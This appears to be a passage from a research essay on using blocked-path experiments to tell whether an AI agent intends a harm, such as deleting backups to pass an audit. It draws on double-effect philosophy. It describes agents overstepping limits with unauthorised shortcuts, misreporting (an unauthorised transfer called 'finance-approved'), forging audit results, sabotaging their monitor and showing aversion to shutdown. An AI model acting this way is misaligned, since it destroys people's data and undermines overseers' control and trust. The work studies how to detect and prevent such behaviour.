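To find out whether the agent sought the loss only to pass the audit, the experimenter posts a notice on the server before the agent starts, stating that the auditor has finished and the agent has passed. The agent then no longer needs the loss to pass, but if it wanted the loss as an end, it has as much reason to cause it as before.

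The same reasoning works for longer chains of actions. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot has to fetch coffee, so it acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. They count all three steps as intended, because the robot would skip any step whose result was guaranteed without it. If someone else had already brought the coffee, the robot would have no reason to take any of these steps.

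Mixed motives complicate the result. Suppose again that the loss is worth 5 points to each agent, and that a copy of the backups survives on a second disk after a harm block. One agent values the loss only because it helps the agent pass the audit, and another values it only for its own sake. A third gets 2 of its 5 points from passing the audit and 3 from the loss itself.

| Effort of deleting the copy | Audit | Wants only to pass | Wants only the loss | Wants both |
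|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Still open | Deletes the copy | Deletes the copy | Deletes the copy |
| 2 points | Passed regardless | Stops | Deletes the copy | Deletes the copy |
| 4 points | Still open | Deletes the copy | Deletes the copy | Deletes the copy |
| 4 points | Passed regardless | Stops | Deletes the copy | Stops |

The agent with both motives behaves just like one that wants only the loss when deleting the copy takes 2 points, and like one that wants only to pass the audit when it takes 4. An agent that stops therefore needed the audit to make the deletion worthwhile, but it may also have wanted the loss. The experimenter can look for this second motive by making the copy easier to delete and running the test again.

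Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran a comparison of this kind on language-model agents. They gave ten models seven tasks in a terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's credits. In two of the versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

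That is good evidence that the agents mostly took the shortcut as a means. It isn't evidence about whether they pursue harm, since the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that their benchmark records what models do, not "their latent goals".

An agent's behaviour is harder to interpret when it continues after it has stopped serving a purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and the agent did well. The experimenters then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the key still influenced where the agent went. The agent probably treated the key as the kind of object one collects in such a puzzle. It seems unlikely that it had come to value keys for their own sake.

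*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports something similar about threats. Telling models that a game was ending removed the strategic reason for some of their responses, but some models still responded to the prospect of deletion or shutdown. One explanation the paper offers is that training had instilled an aversion that did not depend on how much time was left.

An experimenter can partly distinguish such a pull from a settled aim by combining the two interventions, making the audit pass regardless and also blocking the easiest way to the surviving copy. An agent that only reacts to the word "backup" in a listing will probably not work out a detour to a copy it has no use for. If the tested agent does work one out, and leaves equally prominent worthless files alone, the fourth conclusion becomes much more plausible.

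### Closeness

Every route so far has led to several results at once. When the agent shortens the retention period, the folder empties, the original record disappears and the company loses its data. The agent may be rerouting to bring about any of these. This is the problem of closeness, which came up earlier in the case of the heavy man on the bridge.

Philippa Foot gave the best-known illustration, which Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote in *Quinn on Double Effect*. Explorers trapped in a cave blow up a fat man who is stuck in the exit, and claim they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and foresaw his death. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where the line between intended and foreseen effects falls.

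Delaney (2006) discusses a harder case by Mark Johnston in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see the outside world only on video screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. If the screens show explosions, the enemy will surrender. The attackers set off the weapons over towns, and the enemy surrenders.

Bennett suggested that a terror bomber doesn't need dead civilians, only civilians who look dead. Delaney answers that the bomber makes them look dead by killing them, so the killing is still a means. This answer fails in Johnston's case, because the explosions produce the picture on the screens and the deaths add nothing to it. Even so, most people would say the attackers meant to kill.

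Delaney answers that some results are so tightly linked that a rational agent can't intend one without intending the other. His support for this answer is qualified, because he admits that the link is a matter of judgement and that nobody has given a precise standard for it. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that double effect needs no such standard. Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing an action determines what someone intended.

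An experimenter can leave this dispute open and ask which result the agent would pursue if one could occur without the other. With Johnston's attackers, the experimenter could evacuate a town and tell them so. Their screens would show the same explosion, so attackers who care only about the screens would have no reason to look for an inhabited town.

Johnston's case has an exact counterpart on the server. Suppose the auditor never opens the backups and looks only at a screen that reports whether the monthly clean-up has run. The clean-up also erases the backups:

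clean-up → screen reports it as done

clean-up → backups lost

An agent that wants the screen to change will run the clean-up, which deletes the backups. If the experimenter blocks one way of starting the clean-up, the agent will find another, and the backups will be deleted anyway. Under a harm block, a copy of the backups survives the clean-up, the screen still changes, and the agent leaves the copy alone. This shows that the agent was after the screen change. By the definitions used here, the loss of the backups was incidental, even though it looks intended.

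Shortening the retention period has three results. The experimenter can block that setting and leave other routes open, each of which produces only one of those results.

| Route left open | Folder gone? | Original record gone? | Company loses its other data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the folder to another disk | Yes | No | No |
| Overwriting the one file that holds the record | No | Yes | No |
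| Overwriting every other file in the folder | No | No | Yes |

An agent that is tidying up will again move the folder, and one worried about the audit will overwrite the single file. Only an agent that wants to cause the company a loss has a reason to destroy everything except the record. If the agent overwrites the single file, the experimenter can add a route that hides the file without damaging it, to test whether the agent wants the record destroyed or only hidden from the auditor.

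Delaney describes another way an agent can follow a harm from place to place without needing it. Tuna fishermen look for dolphins, because dolphins are easy to see and swim above the tuna. They cast their nets over the dolphins and often kill them. Delaney thinks one can reasonably say that the fishermen intend to catch the dolphins, even though they would much prefer not to, but he accepts that others may disagree.

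If the dolphins moved, the boats would follow, and this would count as rerouting in a blocked-path test. The backups could guide an agent in the same way. Suppose the backup program leaves large temporary files beside every set of backups, and the agent uses one command to clear both. If the experimenter moves the backups, the agent follows them because it expects to find temporary files there. To control for this, the experimenter can include a set of backups with no temporary files beside it and a pile of temporary files with no backups.

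The agent's own account of its actions won't settle which description is right. Di Nucci quotes a 1941 British Air Staff paper on bombing German towns, which gave the immediate aims as destruction and "the fear of death". The directives he cites contain no mention of killing civilians. An agent might likewise write only "clearing the folder" in its log. The account can also be false. In one run of the shortcut experiment, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

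### When either of two results would be enough

Blocking a harmful path can fail to reveal that an agent pursues the harm if the action serves the agent's purpose in two ways. Di Nucci imagines that Bratman's two pilots have the same goal and the same beliefs. Both think that destroying the munitions and killing the children would each weaken the enemy, and that neither can happen without the other. He asks what could then make their intentions differ, since each pilot has two equally effective means and no strategic reason to prefer one.

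Suppose such a pilot learns that the children have left. He doesn't need to follow them, because destroying the factory is enough for him. If he learns instead that the factory is empty but the children are still there, he also drops the bomb. He therefore acts the same way whichever result the experimenter blocks, and the same way he would have if neither were blocked.

The same situation can arise on the server. Suppose an inspection starts whenever the disk is full, and the agent fails if the inspector finds the original record in any copy of the backups. The agent's only goal is to avoid failing. Deleting the folder frees space, so no inspection starts, and also destroys the backups, so an inspector would find nothing. Either effect alone would be enough for the agent to avoid failing.

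| What the experimenter does | Indifferent agent | Agent that wants to avoid failing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Deletes the folder | Deletes the folder |
| Allows the deletion, keeps a copy | Deletes the folder and stops | Deletes the folder and stops |
| Keeps a copy and keeps the disk full | Looks for space until it gives up | Deletes the copy |
| Makes the backups worthless in advance | Deletes the folder | Does nothing |

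The ordinary harm block, in the second row, suggests that both agents are indifferent to the loss. Blocking both results at once, in the third row, reveals the difference between them. But this shows only that the agent will destroy the backups when free space can't protect it. An agent that thought only about space the first time might well do the same.

The last row is more useful here. Once the backups are worthless, the agent that wants to avoid failing has nothing left to do, so it leaves the disk alone. It would also do nothing if the space were certain to become free. Since guaranteeing either result makes doing nothing just as good, the agent intended both under Ward and colleagues' definition. Blocking each result separately would miss both intentions. An experimenter who suspects that a harm serves a purpose in two ways should therefore also test what the agent does when each result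 is guaranteed.

A failure to reroute supports only a modest conclusion, even with a good capability check. The remaining routes may have required too much effort, for example, or the agent may already have got what it wanted from the part of its action that the experimenter allowed. At most, the experimenter can conclude that the agent didn't value the loss enough to take the routes available in that run.

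### What rerouting does not settle

Rerouting is not evidence that the agent is conscious, because pursuit as defined here doesn't require consciousness. Ward and colleagues likewise distinguish their notion of intention from intentional mental states, and offer it partly so that researchers can discuss what AI systems aim at without assuming the systems have minds like ours.

Whether an agent reroutes also doesn't settle who is to blame, or how much. Ward and colleagues note that the law also recognises indirect intent, which covers side effects that were almost certain. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't need the passengers to die, but that doesn't excuse killing them. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a killer who follows instructions to sneak into a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He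 protests that he intended only to kill a mammal. A blocked-path test would support his claim even though he killed a man, because he would have shot a zebra if he had seen one first.

Judith Jarvis Thomson goes further, in an argument that Delaney reports. Two doctors give dying patients the same dose of morphine. One wants to relieve pain and foresees that the patient will die, while the other enjoys watching people die. Thomson holds that the second doctor is a worse person, but that the doctor's intention doesn't affect whether giving the morphine was permissible. If she is right, the company can learn something about its agent from the rerouting, but not whether the deletion was acceptable. It would have to judge that from what the agent was permitted to do and what it could have checked.

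The test also doesn't show that the agent has a lasting goal, since a language model's aims may change with its instructions. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases in which an agent took the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it in 168 runs each. A result from one task or model would therefore have been a poor guide to the others.

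Some people doubt that a model has a single motive to find. A reader's comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?* discusses a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. When the experimenters asked in the same session whether reading it was legitimate, the model said yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the full record outside that session and asked again, it never said yes. The reader takes this as a sign that the model has no fixed attitude across contexts. The test measured how the model judges an action afterwards, so it doesn't show that what the model pursues is equally unstable. But it is a good reason to repeat the blocked-path test under several prompts before predicting how the model will behave under a new one.

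### What to do after each result

Incidental and pursued harms need different safeguards. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, makes a similar point about a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or only confused. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an example closer to the server case, in which a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict or because it has misunderstood them.

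If the loss was incidental, the administrator can usually prevent it from happening again by closing the harmful routes and supplying a harmless one. Both steps matter. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official way to finish a task and left the forbidden shortcut in place, agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. Locking down the temporary files along with the backup folder could make matters worse in the same way.

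A harmless route can make agents less likely to take the shortcut even if it doesn't complete the task. A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks where they had taken the shortcut most often. With the official way again blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a reminder of the policy or a clear limit in the prompt. The remaining cases came mostly from the budget task, where a single transfer solved the problem. On the server, the administrator could tell the agent which files it may clear and give it a way to report that it can't find 200 GB.

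These measures don't remove the agent's reason for pursuing a harm. If the agent wants the loss as a means of passing the audit, the administrator can remove that reason, for instance by no longer failing the agent for an altered record that it reports itself. If the agent were only trained to leave backups alone, it would still want to pass the audit and could forge the auditor's report instead.

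This distinction also matters when an AI assistant is learning what a person wants. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be trying to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that in some environments, an assistant that mistakes a person's means for ends produces highly undesirable outcomes.

If the agent pursues the loss as an end, the loss serves no further purpose that the company could remove. The company therefore has to retrain or replace the agent, and protect the backups against every route until it has done so.

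After retraining, the experimenter should repeat the test with routes that were not used in training. The agent may have learned only to avoid the routes its trainers penalised, in which case it will turn to the nearest one they left out. If it now leaves the retention setting alone but overwrites the key to an encrypted backup, the training has changed how it destroys the backups but not its goal.
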